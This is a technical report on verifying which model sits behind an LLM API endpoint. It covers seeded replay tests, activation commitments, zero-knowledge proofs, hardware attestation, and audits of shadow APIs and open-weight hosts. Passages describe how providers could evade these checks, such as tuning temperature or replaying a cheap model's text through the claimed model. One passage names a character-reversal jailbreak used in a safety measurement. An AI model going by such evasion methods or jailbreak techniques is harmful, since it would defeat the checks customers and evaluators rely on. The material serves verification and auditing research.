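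In 2024, two research groups, led by Nicholas Carlini and Matthew Finlayson, used this structure to extract internal details of commercial models, including their width. Services already returned only a few logprobs, but customers could reconstruct the rest by raising or lowering the scores of chosen tokens. According to Cai and colleagues, several major providers then removed or restricted that feature, and by 2025 no well-known service gave full access to logprobs.

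A wrong width would have been strong evidence of another model, since rounding the weights doesn't change the width. Cai and colleagues suggest that tracking the space of possible logits would also reveal hidden system prompts. That seems doubtful, because a prompt changes the d internal numbers but not the matrix.

### Replaying an answer with a shared seed

*DiFR*, published in November 2025, describes a check called Token-DiFR that takes the randomness out of the comparison. The provider and the verifier agree on a seed, and the verifier repeats the provider's random choices:

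1. For each possible next token, the provider's software draws a random number from the seed, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the token's logit. It outputs the token with the highest total. Most modern inference programs sample this way.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's whole answer through the claimed weights. One pass gives her the logits at every position.
3. She draws the same random numbers from the seed and finds the token she would have chosen at each position.
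4. She subtracts the total for the provider's token from the total for her own. The gap is zero if the tokens are the same.
5. She caps the largest gaps, averages them all, and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

Suppose her logits are 2.0 for "yes" and 1.6 for "no", the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.6, and the temperature is 1. Her totals are 2.1 and 2.2, so she would choose "no". The provider's rounding differs slightly, so its logits are 2.05 and 1.54, its totals are 2.15 and 2.14, and it outputs "yes". She records the gap of 0.1 between her two totals, which numerical noise can explain. She then takes the provider's "yes" as given when she checks the next token, so one disagreement doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

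With an honest provider, over 98 per cent of tokens match exactly. The next table gives the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. The cache stores a model's calculations about earlier tokens.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | Four-bit weights | Eight-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | over 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
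| 1,000 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.769 |

Three hundred tokens is a few paragraphs. According to *DiFR*, Token-DiFR can also detect eight-bit weights within a few thousand tokens, whereas they barely affected the results of the Rank-based Uniformity Test. Token-DiFR failed to detect the small temperature change because the honest runs came from two types of chip, and the differences between the chips hid it. When the provider and the verifier used the same hardware and software, Token-DiFR detected that change within a few thousand tokens too.

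The verifier still has to decide which set-ups count as honest. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran at full precision on a different inference program, the average gap was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for four-bit weights on the usual program. *DiFR* leaves those runs out of its main honest group because they differ too much. A provider that used that program would probably fail the test even with the right weights.

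Without a shared seed, the verifier can measure how surprising the provider's tokens are on average, but detecting changes such as rounding then takes five to ten times as many samples. A provider can also evade this test. In one experiment, the provider served four-bit weights and lowered the temperature until the average surprise matched an honest provider's. The seedless test then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the change.

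Token-DiFR requires the claimed weights, a provider that accepts seeds, and knowledge of how the provider samples. Its developers haven't tested it with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check. At temperature zero the model makes no random choices, so no seed is needed and anyone can already use the method on hosts of open-weight models. Its developers checked five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way, using about 500,000 tokens for each. Groq scored close to full precision, and Silicon Flow scored close to the eight-bit weights it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra were further away, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest provider could pass this check by serving the right model only at temperature zero.

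### Committing to internal activations

A provider can make the check much shorter by also sending some of the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In TOPLOC, a method from early 2025, the provider sends the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final layer, in compressed form. The verifier runs the same text through the claimed weights and compares the results with the provider's. A different model produces slightly different activations even when it chooses the same token, so every token contributes evidence.

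*DiFR* proposes a variant, Activation-DiFR, where both sides use a shared random matrix to reduce thousands of activations to a few numbers. Activation-DiFR separated four-bit weights from the original with an AUC above 0.999 after two tokens. In the hardest test, detecting an eight-bit cache across two types of chip, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999, compared with 32 for TOPLOC. These figures all come from *DiFR*, which presents a method that competes with TOPLOC.

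Both methods show that the claimed model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A provider could have a cheap model write the answer, run the finished text through the claimed model once, and send genuine activations. *DiFR* argues that the provider would then still have to do the computation it wanted to avoid. But by the paper's own figures, processing finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much as the claimed one, the provider could pass while paying about 30 to 43 per cent of what it would cost to generate the answer with the claimed model.

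### Proving the computation

All the checks so far require the verifier to have the weights or a record of past behaviour. A zero-knowledge proof requires neither. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value computed from the weights that it can't later match to different weights. With each answer it sends a proof of the statement

y = F(W, x, r)

where x is the prompt, r the seed, y the answer, W the committed weights and F the exact procedure for running the model. If the proof is valid, those weights produced that answer, except with a negligible probability of error. "Zero-knowledge" means that the proof reveals nothing else about W. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that a proof certifies only the computation it specifies, so the statement has to include the model and the input.

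Most of a model's computation is matrix multiplication, which can be checked with far less work than it takes to perform. To check a claim that C is the product of A and B, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers v and test whether A(Bv) = Cv. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong C almost never passes. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random checks, in which the prover commits to the matrices and the verifier never sees them.

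The main burden is the prover's work. *DiFR* cites 803 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system, to prove one pass through the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. FlashProve and Sable, both from November 2026, are much faster. FlashProve is a prototype that Anthropic developed with EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and Sable is described in Solberg's *Sable* (2026). The FlashProve figures below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

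| | FlashProve | Sable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Length of text | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Overhead | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check on one processor core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
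| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

FlashProve's overhead is measured against the GPU time an ordinary inference program needs to process a prompt, while Sable's is measured against its own integer version of the model. FlashProve also benefits from Maverick's design, which uses only about 17 billion of its parameters per token. Sable's proofs leak a little information about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them, so Sable suits open-weight models.

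The two systems also prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional mode checks every token in a reply against a looser standard. According to Solberg, FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that the provider cut short passes as a shorter reply. Sable's proof covers every token, the sampling, and the decision to stop.

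A customer can ask for proofs of only a random sample of answers. If the provider has to fix its seeds in advance, she can choose the sample after receiving the answers, so the provider can't use the claimed model only for the requests she audits. If a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, 50 such checks would catch the provider 99.5 per cent of the time, because it couldn't prove an answer that the claimed model wouldn't have given. A substitute might match a single token by luck, but it is very unlikely to match a whole page. If proving an answer takes 72 times the GPU time of generating it, proving one in 1,000 would add about 7 per cent to the total GPU time.

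This only works if the provider serves everyone the exact function in the proof. Ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, whose results vary with the order of additions, so Sable and FlashProve both replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. On one set of texts, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. On two standard tests, its versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary Maverick replies matched the most likely tokens of FlashProve's version in full. An honest provider therefore couldn't prove those replies by the strict standard.

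Song (2026) claims in *FlashProve-Next* to remove this obstacle with proofs for unmodified services, including closed models with hidden prompts. The measurements are on a much smaller scale, with one proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model taking 450 seconds on a GPU. Song has also not yet completed the argument that the newest version hides the weights.

Specialised chips might reduce the cost, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* found that only three of 20 representative designs reported results on machine learning, all for image-processing networks. The software also needs checking. The FlashProve team proved the security of its protocol in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

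### Attestation by the hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner is not supposed to read or alter. It can run the model at nearly normal speed and produce a signed report of the software it has loaded. Cai and colleagues describe how to build a language model service this way:

1. The provider starts a protected virtual machine on a processor from Intel or AMD and connects it over an encrypted channel to an Nvidia GPU with similar protection.
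2. The processor computes a hash of the operating system's core and start-up files. A program in those files checks the rest of the disk, including the inference software.
3. The inference software computes the hash of the weights and checks that each model name always goes with the same hash.
4. The software creates a pair of encryption keys inside the protected machine, and the processor signs a report of what it measured.
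5. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and the measurements against the published software. She then opens an encrypted connection that only the holder of the private key can answer.

The connection ties each answer to the report. The provider doesn't have the key, so it can't insert text from another model. The inference software has to be public so that customers know what the measured program does, but the weights can stay secret.

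Cai and colleagues measured the cost with Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100.

| Measurement | Requests at once | Protected | Unprotected | Cost of protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 71 ms | 65 ms | 9% |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 79 ms | 68 ms | 16% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 99 | 117 | 15% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 943 | 971 | 3% |

A busy service would lose about 3 per cent of its output, far less overhead than a proof that takes dozens of times as long as the answer. But that figure is for a small model on one GPU. Large models run on many connected GPUs, and the traffic between them also needs protection.

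The customer also has to trust the chip makers. A design flaw or a stolen signing key would let someone produce a valid report for software that isn't running. This risk is a particular concern here because the suspected party has the machines in its own building and can take them apart. A mathematical proof doesn't depend on the hardware, and anyone can check it years later. An encrypted connection provides evidence only to the customer who used it, unless the software also signs each answer.

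### From a hash to a published score

A valid proof or attestation report ties an answer to a hash or commitment. A customer who chose the model for its published scores still needs to know that those scores were measured on the same weights.

For an open-weight model, she can link the hash to the benchmark scores herself by downloading the weights, computing the hash and running the benchmark. Sable's commitment is designed so that anyone can recompute it from the public files. But a host that openly converts the weights to eight bits has a file with a different hash, so it also has to publish the conversion program. The benchmark should then be run on the converted weights, because their scores may differ.

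Someone checking a closed model depends on the developer. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* says that laboratories would have to publish a fingerprint, here meaning the commitment, for every model they release. A developer that ran its benchmarks on one model and published the commitment of a cheaper one could still attach a valid proof to every answer. Cai and colleagues suggest treating a closed model's name as an alias for one hash and checking that the hash never changes. That would reveal a later substitution but not one made on the first day.

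An outside evaluator could close this gap by asking for proofs or signed reports during its own tests and publishing the hash with the scores. Ristea and Mavroudis point to firmware audits, which record the hash of the program they examined. The hospital that relied on a refusal rate from March could then check in June whether it was still using the same weights. It would also need to know that the system prompt and filters hadn't changed. A signed report can cover these if they run inside the measured software, but a hash of the weights alone can't. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, would have the same hash.

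Ristea and Mavroudis regard attestation and behavioural fingerprinting as complementary, partly because fingerprinting doesn't need the provider's cooperation. That currently matters a great deal to customers of closed models. When Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026, neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory planned to use the system in a commercial service, according to UA.News.

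## What audits of commercial endpoints have found

Customers of commercial services can't yet ask for proof of which model answered them, so outsiders learn about these services mostly by testing their behaviour. The share of endpoints that failed the identity check was 4 per cent in one audit and 46 per cent in another. Much of that gap comes from differences in which endpoints the auditors picked and what they counted as a failure.

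### Shadow APIs

OpenAI doesn't offer direct access to its models in China, Russia or Iran, and official prices are high for many students and researchers elsewhere. Shadow APIs sell access to these users. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues audited some of these services in *Real Money, Fake Models* (March 2026, later revised), a study from the German information security research centre CISPA. They count a service as a shadow API only if it sells access on its own credentials and doesn't document where it sends requests. This excludes OpenRouter, which discloses its routing.

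Zhang and colleagues found the shadow API services through published research. Of the papers accepted at two machine-learning and language conferences in 2024, 2,113 had public code. The code for 92 of these papers called a language model over an API, and in 21 of the 92 it used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, and repeated the search until no new services turned up. They found 17 services, which appear in the code of 187 papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Fifteen of the 17 services were run by individuals who gave no verifiable identity, and four have since closed.

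The researchers audited three services, which they call A, E and H, because these were popular and open to the public and sold all the models they wanted to test. Individuals operate A and E, while H is a registered company. E resells from more than 54 suppliers and labels some offers as distilled or reverse-engineered, so the researchers used only those labelled as official. They tested eight models at each service, 24 endpoints in total, between September and December 2025.

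The audit used LLMmap to identify the models, with 18 models added to the tool's original list of 42. The table shows the stored template nearest to each endpoint's replies. A "distant match" means that the nearest template belongs to the right model, but its distance from the replies is more than 1.25 times the distance measured on the official endpoint.

| Claimed model | Service A | Service E | Service H |
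| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | match | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | match |
| GPT-5-mini | distant match | match | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | match |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | distant match | match | match |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | match | match | match |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | distant match | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | match | DeepSeek-Chat |

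Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83 per cent) matched the wrong model, and three more were distant matches.

Some of the 11 mismatches are consistent with a seller substituting a cheaper model to save money. Qwen2.5-7B is a small open-weight model, and DeepSeek-Chat answers without the long reasoning that customers of DeepSeek-Reasoner pay for. But in four cases the nearest template belongs to a more expensive model than the claimed one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller has little reason to make such a substitution, so at least some of these four may be LLMmap errors.

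The two GPT-5 endpoints that matched GLM-4-9B are also hard to explain as full substitution. They scored only 2 to 8 points below the official endpoint on AIME 2025, and a model with nine billion weights shouldn't come that close to GPT-5 on competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can keep up with the claimed model on standard tests, but their own check doesn't support this for AIME. Qwen2.5-7B, run by itself, came within two points of GPT-4o-mini on GPQA, but on AIME it scored 3 per cent and GPT-4o-mini scored 14. The services may have sent only some requests to the small model. Or LLMmap, which always returns a model from its list, may have returned the closest of several poor matches. The two endpoints were at distances of 21 and 24 from the GLM template, while the official GPT-5 endpoint was at a distance of 13 from its own template.

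#### How reliable the fingerprint was

To measure LLMmap's error rates, the researchers set up six endpoints. Three served the claimed model, and the other three copied substitutions from the table: GLM-4-9B sold as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash as Gemini 2.0 Flash, and DeepSeek-Chat as DeepSeek-Reasoner. LLMmap raised a false alarm in 3 per cent of its decisions on the honest endpoints and missed the substitution in 5 per cent of its decisions on the others. The MMD test raised a false alarm in 4.7 per cent and missed the substitution in 18.7 per cent.

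With a 3 per cent false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one failure, so 11 failures would be strong evidence that something was wrong. But the six test endpoints were an easy case, because every model behind them was on LLMmap's list and no reseller had added a prompt or changed a setting. In *KBF*'s test, LLMmap flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce seven or eight failures, so 11 would be much less surprising.

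The MMD test gives some independent support. Zhang and colleagues ran it 66 times, on up to four sets of questions per endpoint, and it found a difference 40 times (19 of 22 tests for service A, 14 of 22 for H and 7 of 22 for E). A difference can come from a changed setting rather than a different model, and a pass is only weak evidence that the models match. On AIME, the test found no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro at any of the three services, even though A's endpoint scored 40 points lower than Google's.

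#### The right fingerprint with the wrong answers

The largest drop in performance came from endpoints that LLMmap had matched to the right model. On MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. On a set of legal questions, it scored 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers than through Google.

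Zhang and colleagues think the resellers may be serving the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money, which would leave the fingerprint intact. The three resellers' losses on MedQA were all between 46.5 and 47.2 points, which suggests a common cause. That cause might be a shared supplier or a test setting that, for instance, cut answers short, but the scores alone can't show which.

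The resellers also distorted a safety measurement. The researchers disguised harmful requests by reversing their characters, a known way around safety training, and graded how harmful the answers were from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.90 on one set of requests through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. Anyone who tested the model through a reseller would have reported it as safer than it is.

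Across the 24 endpoints, Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between an endpoint's price, relative to the official price, and its loss of accuracy. They say this refutes the idea that expensive resellers are more faithful, but 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

The study doesn't extend any of these results to the other 14 services. A, E and H were chosen for popularity and coverage, so they aren't necessarily typical, and each service can change its suppliers without notice. The 24 endpoints also come from only three sellers, whose failure rates were very different: five of eight endpoints failed at A, four at H and two at E. The study calls a mismatch between the advertised model and the fingerprint a "deceptive model claim", but says the term doesn't imply intent.

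### Hosts of open-weight models

Parikh's audit, from October 2026, covers companies that host open-weight models and sell access through OpenRouter. It found far fewer mismatches.

Parikh asks for one-word answers to 96 everyday requests, such as "Name a smell" or "Name a poet". A model's profile records how often it gave each answer. To identify an endpoint, he adds up the logarithm of the following score over all its answers, and picks the model with the highest total:

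(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)

Here n is the number of times the model gave that answer before, N is the number of answers in its profile for that question, and V is the number of different answers across all the models, plus one. Suppose V is 10 and an endpoint returns "petrichor" when asked to name a smell. A model that gave that answer six times out of eight scores 6.1/9, or 0.68. A model that never gave it scores 0.1/9, or 0.011. This one answer makes the first model 61 times as likely as the second. The 0.1 keeps one answer from ruling out a model that hasn't given it before.

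The method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5 per cent of trials, using one answer to each of 40 questions. A hidden prompt telling the model that it was "Ava, a friendly assistant" lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points.

Parikh also ran a blind test. He queried ten models through the host DeepInfra under random code names, and recorded the scorer's guesses before looking at the key. All ten guesses were right when he used every question, though with such a small sample the true accuracy could be as low as 69 per cent. Eight were right when he used only the best 20 questions. The test may have been slightly too easy, because DeepInfra is one of OpenRouter's suppliers and some of the reference answers may have come from it.

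#### The audit

OpenRouter normally chooses a host for each request, so Parikh fixed the host and tested 104 endpoints one at a time. Each got all 96 questions four times, and the whole audit cost $7.20. Four endpoints returned no data and four claimed a model without a profile, which left 96 endpoints of 13 models. Of these, 92 matched the claimed model. These are the other four:

| Claimed model | Best match | Rank of the claimed model among 94 | Likely explanation |
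| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 | Another model |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | Unresolved |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | Reasoning switched off |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | Unresolved |

Only the Maverick endpoint clearly served another model, since its token counts and its answers about its name also pointed to Gemma. When Parikh reported this, the provider replied that it was serving Meta's official eight-bit release of Maverick but didn't address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts from its own records, and the endpoint disappeared from OpenRouter's list within a week of the report.

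The Kimi endpoint answered without reasoning, while Kimi K2.5 reasoned every time at other hosts. When Parikh turned reasoning off at four of those hosts, three gave usable answers, and all three also matched Kimi K2. Running Kimi K2.5 with reasoning off would therefore be enough to explain the endpoint's result, although its host could also be serving the older Kimi K2.

He then compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model. This test flagged 22 of the 95 endpoints that had such a peer, including all four in the table. The other 18 still matched the claimed model, so the difference probably came from how the host served it. Of the 15 hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, 11 reasoned on almost every request, three never did, and one did on 38 per cent. A host that serves the wrong model can also cause other hosts to be flagged. Both of the other Maverick endpoints failed this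 test because half of the answers Parikh compared theirs with came from Gemma.

#### Prompts that show up on the bill

Nineteen of the 95 endpoints billed more input tokens than their peers for the same message, which suggests they added text or used a different chat template. Fifteen of the 19 still matched the claimed model. For example, three hosts of Llama 3.3 70B added 25 tokens each, and two matching hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash added 79.

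Some developers' own services seem to add much more text. A one-line question that counts as 12 tokens on GPT-4o was billed as 1,247 on Grok 4.7. From the second request on, 1,152 of those tokens came from a cache, a store of text that the service has already processed, so the added text must be the same every time. Parikh couldn't see what it said, and because all his requests went through OpenRouter, he couldn't tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it.

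#### A contaminated reference

Parikh had collected the reference profiles before the audit and let OpenRouter choose the hosts, so some of the "Maverick" answers could have come from the endpoint that was serving Gemma. The audit would then have compared that endpoint partly with its own answers, which could have made it look more like Maverick than it was.

He estimated the contamination by treating each profile as a mixture of answers from the mismatched endpoint and the matching hosts. The mismatched endpoint's share was 0.5 per cent for Maverick, 2 per cent for Kimi K2.5, 10 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 17 per cent for Mistral Small 3.2. Maverick's low share was partly luck. On the day of the audit, OpenRouter sent four of ten ordinary Maverick requests to the endpoint serving Gemma, so a profile collected that day could have been about 40 per cent Gemma.

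Parikh then built new profiles from hosts that had matched, leaving out whichever endpoint he was scoring. The same four endpoints failed, and 90 of the 91 matching endpoints that he could rescore still passed. The new profiles aren't fully independent of the old ones, which he used to decide which hosts to trust.

### Changes over time

Both audits describe what an endpoint served on particular days, but a customer may use it for months, and the model may change in that time. Researchers began to measure such changes in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In one test, they asked it whether numbers were prime. It answered correctly for 97.6 per cent of 500 primes in March and 2.4 per cent in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

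Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two computer scientists at Princeton, disputed the common view that this result showed GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks without any mathematics. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", while GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) reports that the decline disappeared when Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers. They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but found no evidence that it had lost ability.

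Chen, Zaharia and Zou then revised the test. A passage from the paper, quoted by a reader on AI as Normal Technology (the newsletter's later name), describes 1,000 questions, half about primes and half about composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell on this version, from 84 per cent in March to 51 per cent in June. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50 per cent, close to the June result but well below the March one, so the March version did seem to distinguish primes from composites under that prompt. The June version might have done so with a different prompt, so its lower score doesn't establish that it had lost the ability.

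A change in an endpoint's usual behavior is useful evidence in an identity check, whatever the cause, because the customer only needs to know that the endpoint no longer behaves as it did when she tested it.

#### Stability Monitor

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a system that watches for any such change. Stability Monitor sends an endpoint the same set of prompts every few hours and collects 800 answers of a few tokens each. Another program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. For each prompt, the system then calculates the energy distance between the old answers x and the new answers y:

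E = 2 × average |x − y| − average |x − x′| − average |y − y′|

The first average covers pairs with one answer from each side, and the other two cover pairs from the same side. Suppose the embedding is a single number, 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". If the endpoint used to return "yes" 80 per cent of the time and now returns it 50 per cent, the averages are 0.5, 0.32 and 0.5. The distance is twice the first average minus the other two, or 1 − 0.32 − 0.5 = 0.18. If the endpoint had not changed, the distance would be zero, apart from chance variation.

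The system adds up the distances for all the prompts and gets a p-value by shuffling the answers, as in the MMD test. It then uses e-values to accumulate evidence in a way that allows for repeated checking. If it raised an alarm whenever p was below 0.05, hourly tests would produce more than one false alarm a day on an endpoint that never changed. When the evidence passes a threshold, the system records a change and takes the latest fingerprint as its new baseline.

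To test it, Leshin and colleagues changed an endpoint of their own in five ways while the monitor took a fingerprint every hour.

| Change | Example | New fingerprints needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Precision | Qwen2.5-14B, 16-bit to eight-bit | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

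The temperature change took 14,400 answers to detect. The monitor detected the eight-bit weights immediately, although text-based tests often miss them. Detection was easier because nothing else about the endpoint was changing. The study gives no false-alarm rate over a long period, so it's unclear how often the monitor would flag a commercial endpoint by mistake.

The monitor found large differences between hosts of Kimi K2. In November 2025, Moonshot's own endpoint showed no changes, while DeepInfra's triggered a change event at nearly every fingerprint. DeepInfra may have kept replacing its model, but spreading requests over different machines could have the same effect. In a two-day comparison, each host's fingerprint was closer to another from the same host than to any other host's, so the differences were consistent enough to identify the host.

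In December, the monitor flagged Parasail's endpoint. Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The monitor had correctly detected a change in the answers, but a customer would have been wrong to take this as evidence of a new model.

#### B3IT

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, B3IT, that needs 15 requests instead of 800 every few hours. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable.

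At a very low temperature, a tiny change in the model breaks a tie between two tokens. Suppose the two have equal logits, and an update raises one token's logit by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's share of the answers rises from 50 to 50.25 per cent, which is too small a change to notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995 per cent.

To find border inputs, the verifier sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. Rounding and the small numerical noise of a busy server create exact ties, which would otherwise be expected to be rare. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78 per cent of the 131 endpoints they searched. The verifier stores 50 answers to each of five such prompts and asks for three more at each later check.

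A single prompt isn't enough to tell whether an endpoint has changed. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers will all be the same a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. The method therefore averages over five prompts. In the live test, Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the stored ones for at least four days and then differed from them for at least four more.

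An audit of 53 endpoints over 23 days in early 2026 found eight lasting changes. One occurred on 29 January, when Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, a different model, according to its public change log. Two more, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, affected DeepSeek-V3-0324, which Together had redirected to a newer version a few days earlier. Those hosts may have done the same, but this is unconfirmed. The causes of the other five are unknown.

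Hourly checks with B3IT would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. In tests on altered open-weight models, the MMD test needed about 30 times B3IT's budget to reach similar accuracy. However, border inputs are specific to one model, so the verifier may have to find new ones after a real change, whereas Stability Monitor can keep its prompts and use them to compare hosts. Neither method can identify what changed. B3IT also defines change differently because of its four-day rule, which an endpoint that varied from hour to hour, as DeepInfra's did, might never meet.

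### Why the flagged shares differ

The next table puts these results beside three earlier audits. *AgentProv*'s figure is the one that Parikh reports.

| Audit | Endpoints | Reference | Reason for a flag | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues | Llama models at nine hosts | Meta's weights | Different distribution of answers | 11 of 31 |
| *KBF* | Six models at 11 resellers | Stored answers from the claimed model | Too many changed answers | 12 of 42 |
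| *AgentProv* | Open-weight models on OpenRouter | Official chat template | Different token count | 44% of 75 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Eight models at three shadow APIs | Templates from official endpoints | Another model is nearest | 11 of 24 |
| Parikh, identification | 13 open models on OpenRouter | Profiles collected through OpenRouter | Another model fits better | 4 of 96 |
| Parikh, peer test | The same | Other hosts of the same model | Different distribution of answers | 22 of 95 |
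| Chauvin and colleagues | 53 cheap endpoints | Each endpoint's own past answers | Lasting change within 23 days | 8 of 53 |

Combining these results would not give a meaningful rate of dishonesty. Parikh's two rows come from the same answers, collected on the same day, yet one test flags 4 per cent of the endpoints and the other 23 per cent. The first checks whether another model fits the answers better, so it tolerates small differences in settings. The second flags any detectable difference.

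Audit results also depend on which market is tested. An anonymous reseller of GPT-5 pays for each request it passes on, so it can save a lot by substituting a small model. A host of an open-weight model gets the weights for free, and its easiest savings come from compressing them or limiting how much the model reasons. Results can also depend on which models are tested within one audit. *KBF* flagged most resellers of Claude Opus 4.6 but none of those selling GPT-5.4. None of the auditors drew a random sample of the market.

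The same endpoint can pass or fail an audit depending on the reference. The Mistral endpoint that failed Parikh's audit is the developer's own, and it is the outlier among hosts of Mistral Small 3.2. An auditor who used the developer's endpoint as the reference, as people usually do for closed models, would have flagged the other hosts instead.

The threshold for failure has a smaller but visible effect. If Zhang and colleagues had counted distant matches as failures, the failure rate would have been 14 of 24, or 58 per cent. Some audits, such as Artificial Analysis' Endpoint Accuracy Index, compare scores and don't measure identity.

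For a customer who buys an open-weight model through OpenRouter and cares only about the weights, the most relevant row is Parikh's first test, in which one of 96 endpoints clearly served another model. Together's redirect, which the company had announced, is the only other flag in the table for which separate evidence confirms that a different model was served.

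## Cases in which the published record described a different system

When auditors find that an endpoint doesn't match its published record, they usually have to guess why. In several cases since 2024, a developer, leaderboard operator or government tester has explained how the system people used differed from the published one. The two systems often had the same name but different checkpoints, filters or settings, and few of the cases involved a secret swap for another company's model.

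### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, then the second-highest there. LMArena is a public site where visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. The rating belonged to "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a different model from the one people could download.

LMArena confirmed this within days. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, it said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then tested the released version, and AiNews reported that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

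Meta did not dispute the difference. It told reporters that it often tries several variants and had optimised this one for chat. According to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had labelled the entry as experimental. But readers were not told that the result did not apply to the freely available model.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the release, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had fudged the results a little and used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun did not run the Llama team, but if he is right, some of Maverick's other published scores may also come from variants that nobody outside Meta can run.

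Comparing outputs could have shown that the leaderboard entry differed from the released model. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, and The Decoder (2025) reports that the variant's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. A verifier could run 100 of the same prompts on the released weights and count how often the leaderboard variant's answer is longer. If both sets come from the same model with the same settings, the count should be near 50, and a count outside the range 40 to 60 would point to a difference. A system prompt asking for lively, detailed answers could produce the same difference as changed weights.

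LMArena has since tightened its rules. Its policy of September 2025 limits the leaderboard to generally available models.

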